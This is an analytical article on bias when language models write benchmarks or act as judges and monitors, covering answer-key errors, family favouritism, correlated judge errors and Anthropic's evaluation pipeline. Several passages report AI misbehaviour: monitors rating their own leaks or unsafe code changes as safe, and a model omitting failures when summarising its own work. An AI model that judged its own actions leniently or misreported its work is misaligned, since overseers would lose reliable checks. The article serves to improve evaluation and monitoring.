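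There is little evidence that repetition loops cause the bias. Gemini carried the repetition over into 90.4% of its translations of its own broken Aymara texts, compared with 94.2% for each of the other models. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 52 texts, in which case the difference would be two translations. More broken texts also did not mean more bias. When the metric did the scoring, GPT had nearly twice Gemini's bias but about a quarter as many broken texts. Ordinary habits of vocabulary and phrasing are a more likely cause of the bias than breakdowns.

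The bias mostly disappeared when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, ranging from −0.15 to +0.14. The variety of words also differed much less among the models' English texts. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model's writing is less distinctive in a language it knows well. But the bias shrank just as clearly when the models only scored translations of human-written texts. Averaged over Bemba and Aymara or over all four languages, it was about −0.3 to −0.4 for translation into English and between −0.11 and +0.10 for translation from English. The models' writing style cannot explain that change, so the direction of translation must also matter in some other way.

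A second task gave similarly mixed results. The models wrote open-ended prompts for a chatbot, answered them, and scored the answers. Gemini's bias was close to zero in English and Korean but −0.39 in Bemba, and Claude's went from about zero to −0.18. GPT's was about −0.2 in all three languages, so a good command of a language evidently doesn't always prevent the bias.

Bias is also harder to measure for well-resourced languages. In a trial with Chinese-to-English translation, nearly all the scores were close to the maximum that each judge gave. Every model still ranked itself first, but by less than a tenth of a point. The small gap may mean that the models were less biased, or only that the test left little room for scores to differ.

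### Filtering for variety

If repetitive texts cause the bias, discarding them should reduce it. Xu and colleagues selected the 50 most similar, the 50 most varied and a random 50 from each model's 200 texts in Bemba and Aymara.

| Scorer | Texts | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Most alike | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Metric | Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Metric | Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | +0.045 |
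| The model itself | Most alike | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| The model itself | Random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| The model itself | Most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

When the metric did the scoring, more varied texts reduced the bias for all three models. Xu and colleagues call the effect on Claude modest, but in their figures it is the largest of the three. The reduction is their best evidence that repetitiveness contributes to the bias, because the bias changed when they changed the texts.

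Filtering is a weak remedy. The fair comparison is with the random texts, which are roughly what someone who didn't filter would have. Against these, when the model does its own scoring, filtering removes about a quarter of Gemini's bias, 3% of Claude's and none of GPT's. It also requires writing four texts for every one kept. Changing the scorer reduces the bias much more. On Claude's random texts, replacing Claude with the metric cuts the bias from −0.616 to −0.053.

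A model-written benchmark can still work when its author is not among the candidates and the candidates differ widely. Gemini, GPT and Claude each built a Bemba benchmark to rank three weaker open models, and all three benchmarks ranked them in the same order.

### Answer keys that contain the author's mistakes

Unlike translation, mathematics and multiple-choice questions have a single right answer, and a model that writes such questions usually writes the answer key too. If it calculates 7 × 8 as 54, it may put 54 in the key and then give 54 as its answer. This shared error makes the program mark 54 as correct and a better model's 56 as wrong, without any favouritism.

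Yuan and colleagues measured the bias against human-written benchmarks, a firmer standard than the opinion of peers. Because benchmarks differ in difficulty, they first divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. The bias is this ratio on the model's own benchmark minus the ratio on the human one:

bias = (own accuracy ÷ reference accuracy), on the model's benchmark − (own accuracy ÷ reference accuracy), on the human benchmark

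Suppose a model scores 66% on its own benchmark, where the reference models average 60%, and 50% on a human benchmark, where they average 50%. Its bias is 66/60 − 50/50 = 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10. A positive number means the model looks too good, whereas in Xu's formula a negative number means this.

Across seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Yuan and colleagues then isolated three possible sources by replacing one part of a human-written benchmark at a time.

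| Source of bias | What they tested the model on | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Human questions with the model's key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | The model's questions, reworded and answered independently | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style of writing | Human questions reworded by the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These percentages are approximate because the three sources add up to more than the total bias, so they must overlap. OpenAI's o3-mini did the independent rewording and answering in place of human annotators. Two of the seven models are also OpenAI's, so o3-mini may share some of their mistakes.

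The human benchmarks were also an imperfect standard. A statistical check suggested that two models had been trained on the mathematics questions and four on the language understanding questions. Such training inflates a model's score on the human benchmark and hides some of its bias towards its own benchmark.

Models can score higher on average against answer keys they wrote themselves, even without any intention to cheat. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and model A picks "yes" 90% of the time while model B picks it 60%. Each writes a key and later answers the question afresh. A agrees with its own key with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and B with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, for an average of 0.67. If they swap keys, each agrees with the other's key with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.

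Yuan and colleagues prove the general version. For T models, let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y. Let E₁ be the average score when every model uses its own key, and E₂ the average over all pairings of a model with a key. Then

E₁ − E₂ = (1/2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]² ≥ 0

In the example, E₂ is 0.625 and the difference is 0.045. The formula doesn't include the right answer to the question, so whenever models differ from one another, they gain on average from using their own keys, regardless of which model is correct. An individual model can still score lower with its own key. B scores 0.52 with its own key and 0.58 with A's, because A is more consistent.

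### Pooling benchmarks from several models

Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy, also called Silencer, in which several models write benchmarks together. The models share their lists of topics, reword one another's questions, and revise their answer keys after seeing how the others answered. Silencer then merges the benchmarks into one, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the merged result, and recalculates the weights until they stabilize.

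| Stage | Bias, mathematics | Bias, language understanding | Bias, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own benchmark | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| After sharing, rewording and revising | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| After merging with equal weights | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| After merging with adjusted weights | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Across all the settings tested, including a second method of writing benchmarks, the average bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between scores on the model-written and human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. In exchange, the models had to process about 30% more text.

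Most of the improvement comes from the merging. Repairing individual questions helped surprisingly little, given that wrong answer keys were the main source of bias. This is probably because the repairs raised the keys' accuracy, as judged by o3-mini, only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

Merging benchmarks reduces bias largely by dilution. When three models contribute, only about a third of the questions are a given model's own, so a bias of 0.100 shrinks to roughly 0.033. In mathematics, Yuan and colleagues measured a bias of 0.031 after merging three benchmarks with equal weights, and 0.008 after merging seven. Dilution doesn't correct mistakes that all the contributors share. The adjusted weights could make those mistakes worse, because a benchmark that was right where the others were wrong would agree less with the merged result and so lose weight.

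### Checks on newer models

The evidence from 2026 comes mainly from people who used models to help build benchmarks, then checked whether each model did better on questions from its own family. They were testing their own work and presumably hoped to find no bias. On average they found very little, though a few models were exceptions.

*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful of these checks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 wrote 1,800 programming tasks, which human reviewers screened. Nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, then attempted them. The analysis adjusted for each model's general ability and for differences in difficulty between the three sets of tasks, and found that models had no significant advantage on tasks written by a model from the same family. Rankings on any two of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.91.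 None of the nine models had written any of the tasks, so the study tests whether a model's tasks favour newer models in its family, not whether they favour the model itself.

Raw comparisons need more care, because one family may write harder questions. In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), eight model families wrote computer science questions. GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on their own family's questions than on the others', but Claude scored 9.1 points lower and Qwen 3.1 points lower. Zheng and colleagues warn that such gaps may reflect difficulty, which their other results allow us to check roughly. The whole panel of models scored about four points lower on Qwen's questions than on the rest, which is more than enough to explain Qwen's gap. The panel scored only about three points lower on Claude's questions, which leaves about six points of Claude's gap unexplained.

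An average near zero can also hide large effects in both directions. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested models as tool-using agents on tasks from several model families. On average, models scored only 0.5 points higher on their own family's tasks. But glm-5.1 scored 25.5 points higher and gpt-5.4-mini 28.2 points higher, while minimax-m3 and claude-haiku-4.5 scored almost 20 points lower. These are also raw gaps, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of them.

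This benchmark could also favour models from the same family as those that produced its tasks. Each task comes from a recording of a model that completed it. A new model gets results from that recording, and it fails if it tries a route the first model never took. A model from the same family may well be more likely to take the same route. When Kamiński and colleagues recalculated each model's score without tasks from its own family, glm-5.1 fell from second place to third and the ranking otherwise barely changed. This precaution is easy to take in any benchmark whose tasks come from several models.

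Some of the other reassuring results are weak. *SemVerBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand software version rules, had only 60 questions from each model family. GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on its own family's questions. The difference was not statistically significant, but a sample this small could easily miss a real advantage of that size. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports that none of four model families came first on the benchmark it wrote, but a family that started far enough behind can gain from its own benchmark without coming first. *MentalBench* (2026), on psychiatric diagnosis, made a more direct comparison. GPT-5.1 was slightly less accurate on its own cases (0.355) than on cases from two other models (0.367 and 0.360).

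These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because the newer benchmarks mostly avoid the conditions that produced the largest biases. They combine questions written by several models, check the answer keys or score by running code, and seldom let a model grade its own work. *SOMA* (2026), a video-understanding test, goes further by having Gemini 2.5 Flash only fill in fixed question templates, while set rules derive the answers from existing video annotations. The builders also removed any question that Gemini and at least one other model could answer without watching the video.

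Model-written tests appear to be more reliable for comparing systems than for measuring how good any one of them is. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, 2025) found that testing search engines with model-written queries and relevance labels could significantly distort absolute scores but had less effect on relative ones. Builders can check whether a comparison holds by having another model write a new version of the benchmark. *RoleConflictBench* (2025), which concerns conflicts between social roles, did this and found that the rankings stayed much the same.

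A model can also shape a benchmark by choosing which questions to keep. *AutoCodeBench* (2025), a programming test in 20 languages, used a fairly weak DeepSeek model to remove easy problems. The model was poor at less common languages, so it probably failed to recognise many easy problems in them and left them in. Its builders think this is why the top models did better in those languages than in popular ones such as Python. Comparing model families would not reveal this distortion, because it makes the same languages look easier for every strong model.

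## Models that judge their own work or that of close relatives

In the translation experiment by Xu and colleagues, each model's bias towards itself grew when the model also did the scoring. A judge model can overrate its own work through self-preference, where it scores its output higher than the quality warrants, or through shared error, where it misses a mistake because it makes the same one. Hiding who wrote a text may reduce self-preference, but it can't help a judge notice an error that it believes is correct.

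### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

In the usual experiment, a model compares two answers to the same question, one of them its own, and picks the one it rates higher. A model that mostly picks its own answers may still be fair, because a strong model writes better answers than a weak one. Researchers therefore need an independent way to tell which answer is better.

Mathematics and programming questions make this fairly easy, because a program can check the answers. Suppose a judge compares its answers with a rival's on 100 questions. Its own answer is better on 60 of them, and it picks its own on 57 of those. The rival's answer is better on the other 40, but the judge still picks its own on 20. It has chosen itself 77 times and deserved to win 60 times, which is a bias of 17 points. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split such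 a bias into two parts:

bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − d)

Here a is the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better, u is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and d is how often it does so when that answer is better. In the example, the total bias is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17. The harm comes from u, the rate of undeserved wins. The total bias can be near zero even when u is high, if the judge also fails to recognise many of its own good answers.

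Open-ended questions have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's verdicts with those of three unrelated "gold" judges, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. This comparison can separate a judge's preference for its own answers from real quality, but only as far as the gold judges' verdicts are accurate.

Roytburg and colleagues argue that even a perfect answer key isn't enough to show that a judge favors its own work. A judge tends to give bad answers to questions it finds hard, and it will probably misjudge answers to those questions too, whoever wrote them. They therefore replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and checked whether the judge's preference changed. In the example, the judge picked its own worse answer on 20 of 40 questions. If it also picks another model's worse answer on 18 of the 40, only two of those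 20 mistakes are related to authorship.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, using 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and the remainder was not statistically significant in about half of the experiments. One of the earlier studies, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), had linked GPT-4's self-preference to its ability to recognise its own summaries. With the control, GPT-4 was about 20 points less likely to pick its own inferior news summaries than other models' inferior ones.

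The effect still appeared in some larger models. The table gives results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, for five sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, in billions of parameters.

| Model size | Chance of picking its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| 7 billion | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| 14 billion | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
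| 32 billion | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| 72 billion | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

The figure for the largest model comes from only 50 questions, and all these models are now old. Still, the figures rose with model size, which is a reason not to assume the problem has gone away. Earlier work had recommended asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict. This helped in some cases but made things worse in others, particularly for Qwen models.

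The 89.6% that the control removed also matters. If a judge and another model have both learned the same falsehood, the judge will pick the wrong answer whichever model wrote it. The control correctly counts this as poor judgement instead of self-preference, but a developer who has the judge grade its own answers still gets a score that is too high.

### Preference for the same family

Developers often have a model graded by another model from the same family, so a judge's preference for its relatives matters as much as a preference for its own text. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested for family preference with four families of open models, each in two sizes, and no judge rated its own text. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts.

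To test for favouritism, Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and compared the judges, asking whether Qwen's answers got more support from the Qwen judge than from the other three. Support is the share of comparisons won, with a tie counting as half. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for other families would be misleading, because Qwen's answers may really be better.

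| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Lift from its own judge | Result of the natural comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | +5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | +5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | −0.4 |

The Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families equally, but Yi's answers were weaker, so the natural comparison makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi not biased at all. The average lift a judge gave its own family was 6.7 points. That is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard.

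Human judgements of quality did not explain the family effect. Two annotators who didn't know which model had written what agreed on 266 of 400 comparisons, and adding their verdicts to the analysis barely changed the estimated effect. The annotators disagreed often, so this is a rough control, but it is independent of the judge models.

Familiarity explains more of the family effect. A judge assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and pieces of text from its own family were about twice as predictable to it as pieces from other families. Accounting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity causes the effect. If it does, a judge can favour its relatives without recognising them, and removing the author's name will not prevent this bias.

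The order of the two answers affected the judges much more than family preference did. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order, the judges changed their choice of winner in 55.4% of cases. The researchers counted these reversals as ties, which removes the order effect but may also hide some family preference.

### Self-attribution bias

An agent often checks its work in the same conversation in which it did the work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that this placement alone can make a model more lenient. As a baseline, they asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate an action that a user presented in a new conversation. They also had the models rate the same action in the reply that contained it, or in answer to a follow-up question.

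In one experiment, a model rated its own fixes for problems from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems with tests that show whether a fix works. When the model rated the fixes in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working fix had a 0.99 chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. This measure, called the AUROC, fell to 0.92 when the model rated its fix after a follow-up question, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in one reply. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for broken fixes.

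Models sometimes rated an action as far less risky when it was their own. In a simulation where models could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. In one of the programming experiments, models were five times as likely to approve an unsafe code change when it appeared as their own.

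Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. Average scores under different statements of authorship were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The bias appeared when the conversation itself implied that the model was the author, and it was strongest when the model really had written the code. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes with a score of 0.99 even when they appeared in its own earlier turn. Giving models more room to reason brought no consistent improvement.

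Developers usually test monitors on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. The bias is often weak or absent on those examples, so a monitor may do worse on its own actions than it did on the test. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is uncertain. Developers can easily remedy the bias by copying the action into a new conversation and asking for the rating there.

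### Anthropic's label test

Anthropic has Claude models read large numbers of transcripts of other Claude models' behaviour, so leniency towards relatives could distort its safety results. The company checks for this by telling a judge that Claude wrote a transcript and seeing whether the score rises. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the method. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.)

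The judge reads artificial transcripts of an agent at work. In some, the agent does something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The judge scores the safety of the behaviour from 0 to 10. The instructions attribute each transcript either to Claude or to another company's leading model, but a small Claude model that is not among the judges wrote all of them. The bias is the average score under the Claude label minus the average under the other label. Anthropic runs four versions of the test, with and without a reminder that the judge is Claude, and with and without reasoning before the score.

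| Judge | Extra points for the Claude label, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 |
| An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview | Less than 0.1, not significant |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Up to 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None measurable |

The figures for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. Progress has not been steady. The later Claude Mythos 5.1 again gives Claude models modestly better grades.

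The test is well designed for a narrow purpose. The same model wrote every transcript, so the quality is equal under both labels and no judge can recognise its own style. That also means the test can't detect favouritism that works through style, the kind that the predictability results of Awuni and colleagues suggest. The test also depends on an explicit statement of authorship, the cue that had little effect in the experiments of Khullar and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic. A judge could therefore score zero on the label test and still be lenient towards text that resembles its own or towards an action in its own earlier turn.

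### How often two judges miss the same fault

A second judge is useful only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose each of two judges misses a share e of all faults, and let r be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Then

chance that both miss a fault = e² + r × e(1 − e)

If two judges each miss a fault with probability e, and their misses have correlation r, the chance that both miss it is e² + r·e(1 − e). The first term is the chance for independent judges, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each judge misses 10% of faults, independent judges both miss 1%. With r = 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4%.

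| Correlation | Faults that both judges miss, out of 1,000 | Share of the first judge's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 37 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 64 | 64% |
| 1 | 100 | 100% |

A second judge would catch 90% of what the first one missed if their misses were independent, but only 36% if their misses had a correlation of 0.6.

Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If the errors in n judges' numerical scores all have correlation r with one another, the average score is only as precise as the average from n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. With r = 0.6, three judges are as precise as about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more judges can never raise that figure above 1.67.

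Judges whose errors are correlated agree more often, which can make them look more reliable. If two judges each wrongly pass 10% of bad transcripts and their errors are independent, they give the same verdict on 82% of those transcripts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they agree on 92.8%, even though neither judge is more accurate.

### Measured agreement on errors

Researchers have mostly studied shared errors with multiple-choice questions, and the statistics they use are easy to confuse. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. Both are wrong on 12 questions, and they pick the same wrong answer on nine of those. The correlation between their errors is (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16 = 0.5. Their rate of agreement when both are wrong is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides the cases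 with the same wrong answer by all cases where at least one model is wrong, which here gives 9 ÷ 28, or 32%. Of these three figures, only the correlation of 0.5 belongs in the formula.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In HELM, a large collection of benchmark results, two Llama models did so on 97% of such questions, which is unsurprising because one was built on the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no announced connection between them. Agreement that high is reason to suspect an undisclosed common origin. Either way, models from different companies don't necessarily make different errors.

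Errors overlap heavily even across many models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On a question with four options, two failing models choosing at random among the wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. The researchers attribute the overlap to wrong options that look attractive.

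*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a smaller comparison, found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several Claude models shared confident errors. All four models in the comparison got six of the 46 difficult science questions wrong. On questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude models both got wrong, each model mostly repeated its answer when asked again. The result is exploratory because there were so few questions, and at least one of the comparisons was not statistically significant.

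*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that more accurate models make more similar errors. If this holds for judges, better models would miss fewer faults, but a second judge would catch a smaller share of the faults the first one missed. Part of the correlation among the best models may come from mistakes in the answer keys, which would be less worrying. When a key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same error, and such questions make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors as the model improves.

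None of these studies measured judges reading transcripts for unsafe behaviour, so a correlation of 0.6 is an illustration, not an estimate for Claude or any other model family. The studies make independence a poor assumption, but they don't show what correlation to assume instead.

### The evaluators of Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, shows how many steps of an evaluation can depend on related models.

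| Task | Model that did it |
|---|---|
| Summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and rate the summaries for surprising or concerning behaviour | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Probe Opus 4.8 in about 1,300 scenarios and score what it did | Claude Mythos Preview, and separately a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards |
| Score about 1,000 conversations for adherence to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have | Claude Opus 4.7 |
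| Review a draft of the assessment against internal discussions | Claude Mythos Preview |

Anthropic also reports more than a hundred hours of expert time and manual inspection of hundreds or thousands of transcripts. In the review of training, however, researchers worked from the summaries and related transcripts. If Opus 4.7 did not identify a behaviour as odd and left it out of a summary, the later rating of that summary could not restore it, and a researcher reading the summary would have had no reason to open the transcript.

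Anthropic notes that the two investigators in the scenario tests generally agreed. Swapping one for the other never turned a significant result in favour of one model into a significant result against it. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on the quirks of a single investigator, but much weaker evidence that the results are correct, since both investigators are Claude models and would also agree if they shared a blind spot.

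The company acknowledges that scores from Opus 4.7 "may inherit that model's biases", and that a model may score well because it reasons about situations as its grader does. But it doubts that this contributed much to Opus 4.8's strong results on the constitution test, citing the label test. This defence is flawed because the label test cleared Opus 4.8, but the grader was Opus 4.7, which had a bias of up to 0.4 points.

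The slip may not matter much for favouritism. The constitution test compared four Claude models, so general leniency towards Claude would have raised the scores of all four. Opus 4.7 also gave its successor scores at least as high as its own, within the margin of error, on all 15 dimensions, which would be unlikely if it strongly favoured itself.

A label test cannot detect errors that the judge shares with the model it judges. Suppose Claude models tend to mistake a certain kind of evasive reply for tact. Opus 4.8 gives such a reply, which deserves a 5 for honesty, but Opus 4.7 scores it 7 and would still score it 7 if told that another company's model had written it. The label test subtracts one score from the other, so the two-point error cancels out and the measured bias is zero.

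Mythos Preview's review of the draft shows that a closely related model can still be a useful critic. It called the draft broadly accurate but objected that no evaluation specifically tested whether Opus 4.8 was gaming its training, and Anthropic agreed that better measurements were desirable. The episode also shows how easily a reviewer can copy an earlier review. When Mythos Preview wasn't told to avoid earlier reviews, it found its review of the Opus 4.7 assessment in Anthropic's internal messages and wrote a very similar one.

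Anthropic's best answer to the problem of shared error comes from tests other than the label test. The UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs ran their own tests. The institute also worked with the nonprofit Meridian Labs to run Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic originally released. The Petri run used 346 scenarios, with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as investigators. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored every transcript. Opus 4.8 was the best-behaved publicly available model on nearly all of six measures, so its good results do not depend on Claude judges alone.

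### Judges from other families

Adding judges from other model families, as Petri did, reduces both self-preference and shared error, though how much depends on the setup. In Petri, Opus 4.7 still contributed a third of every score, so averaging diluted any bias it had but did not remove it. Anthropic published only the average of the three judges, so readers can't see whether GPT-5.5 and Gemini were stricter than Opus 4.7. Separate scores from each judge would be more informative and would take little extra work to publish.

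A mixed panel can also be unfair to developers who have no model on it. Awuni and colleagues found that a judge of the same family lifted a candidate's result by an average of 6.7 points. On a panel of four families with equal votes, a candidate with one relative among the judges would gain about 1.7 points over an equally good candidate with none. In their data, changing the make-up of a panel that gave every family equal weight altered 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes.

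One solution is to exclude each model's relatives from judging it, as Contreras did. But different models then have different judges, and a model may do well only because its judges tend to give higher scores. Researchers can correct for this if they plan ahead and have all the judges rate a common set of answers as well.

Majority voting does not remove the errors that most judges share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models made independent errors and each was right only 70% of the time, a majority of them would be right on about 95% of questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but choosing its answer would require knowing which model was right each time.

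For safety checks, a developer can send a transcript to a person whenever any judge flags it, instead of taking a vote. A fault then escapes only if every judge misses it. Suppose that two judges each miss 10% of faults, and that the correlation between their misses is 0.3 if they come from different families and 0.6 if they come from the same one. Together, the judges from different families would miss 3.7% of faults, compared with 6.4% for judges from the same family. Sending every flagged transcript to a person also produces more false alarms. If two independent judges each wrongly flag 5% of sound transcripts, together they would flag nearly 10%, so people would have to read almost 30,000 transcripts in a review of 300,000.

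### Planted cases with known answers

The surest way to find out what judges miss is to insert known faults into some transcripts, mix these with sound ones, and count how many faults each judge finds. This gives each judge's error rate and, with two judges, the correlation between their errors. Suppose each judge misses 20 of 200 planted faults, and both miss the same 13. Then e is 0.1, the chance of a joint miss is 13 ÷ 200 = 0.065, and r is (0.065 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09, or about 0.6. This estimate is imprecise because each judge missed only 20 faults, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8.

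Anthropic already has material for measuring the errors that judges share. The label test uses transcripts in which an agent sometimes does something unacceptable, but the company reports only how the label changed the scores. If it also reported how many of the unacceptable actions each judge passed, and how often two judges passed the same one, readers would have some evidence of shared error.

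Another of Anthropic's evaluations gives a model the record of a programming session with faults such as failed tests and missing features, presents it as the model's own work, and asks for a summary. Opus 4.8 left out important problems in 3.7% of cases, and Mythos Preview did so in 27.6%. Mythos Preview's rate is a concern because it was one of the investigators that scored Opus 4.8, but it may not miss problems as often in that role. An investigator's job is to look for problems, whereas this evaluation never asked the model to do so. A fair estimate of how often investigators miss problems would require planting faults in the transcripts they read.

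The results of Khullar and colleagues show one way planted cases can mislead. A monitor that scores 0.99 on examples from elsewhere may score 0.89 on its own actions, so the planted faults should include some that the monitor produced, placed where it will encounter them in use. The cases should also be realistic, because a judge might examine a transcript more carefully if it looks like a test, and Opus 4.8 easily told Anthropic's fully simulated sessions from real ones.

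Planted faults are also limited to those that a person or model can come up with. A Claude model asked to invent faults may leave out the ones that Claude judges would miss, just as a model that writes its own test can put its mistakes in the answer key. Real incidents are a better source of faults, especially incidents where a user or an outside tester found a fault after every judge had passed the transcript. Even these are a selective sample, because they include only the faults that somebody noticed.

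## What happens when designers validate their own instruments

Psychologists have studied this problem for longer than AI researchers have. Designers of a questionnaire or risk score often test how well it works, and other teams test it too, so a reviewer can compare their results. The authorship effect, which some psychologists call the allegiance effect, is the finding that an instrument performs better in studies by its designers than in studies by others.

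Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini (2008), in *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?*, reported early evidence that tools for predicting whether an offender will reoffend perform better in studies by their own designers. Scores correlated with reoffending at 0.37 in those studies and at 0.28 in independent ones. A tool tends to look best on the data used to build it, but the gap remained significant when Blair and colleagues left out the initial validation studies.

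### Nine tools for predicting violence

Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, reviewed the nine tools that clinicians most often use to judge whether a prisoner or psychiatric patient will become violent or commit another crime. The review covered 83 studies, with 104 samples totaling 30,165 people. About 31% of them offended over an average of four and a half years.

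The reviewers measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR), which compares how readily a tool flags people who go on to offend with how readily it flags people who don't. In this invented example, a tool rates 1,000 people:

| | Rated moderate or high risk | Rated low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Later offended (300 people) | 240 | 60 |
| Did not offend (700 people) | 274 | 426 |

The odds of a flag are 240 to 60 for those who offended and 274 to 426 for those who did not. Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio:

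DOR = (240 ÷ 60) ÷ (274 ÷ 426) = 4 ÷ 0.643 = 6.22

A useless tool would score 1. The ratio doesn't depend on how common offending is, because doubling the number of offenders would double both numbers in the first row and leave the odds unchanged.

The pooled odds ratio was 6.22 in studies with a designer among the authors (95% range 4.68 to 8.26) and 3.08 in independent studies (2.45 to 3.88). If the tool in the example flagged 200 of the 300 offenders (67%) instead of 240 (80%), with the same number of false alarms, its odds ratio would be 3.11, close to the independent figure. A tool with twice the odds ratio therefore does not necessarily catch twice as many offenders.

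Readers had little chance to allow for this. A designer or translator of the tool was an author on 25 studies, and none of the 25 disclosed this as a conflict of interest. Six of the 16 journals involved asked for such disclosures in their instructions to authors. Singh and colleagues note that some authors may have reported the conflict to a journal that then chose not to print the disclosure.

### Reasons to doubt a simple reading

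Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers, and those 12 were spread over 10 studies. Some samples lacked the data for the main comparison, and the published statistics imply that 11 designers' samples were compared with 83 independent ones. No tool had more than three samples from its designers, so the reviewers could not compare results tool by tool.

| Studies compared | DOR, designers | DOR, independent |
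|---|---|---|
| Tools with a fixed scoring formula | 5.38 | 2.56 |
| Tools that guide a professional's judgement | 8.60 | 5.07 |
| Journal articles | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| Theses, reports and conference papers | 8.73 | 3.07 |

Designers' studies used judgement-based tools more often, and those tools did better regardless of who tested them, but this explains little of the gap. When the two kinds of tool are given equal weight in both groups of studies, the designers' ratio is still about 1.9 times as high. When Singh and colleagues analysed each kind of tool separately, they found no significant effect for either.

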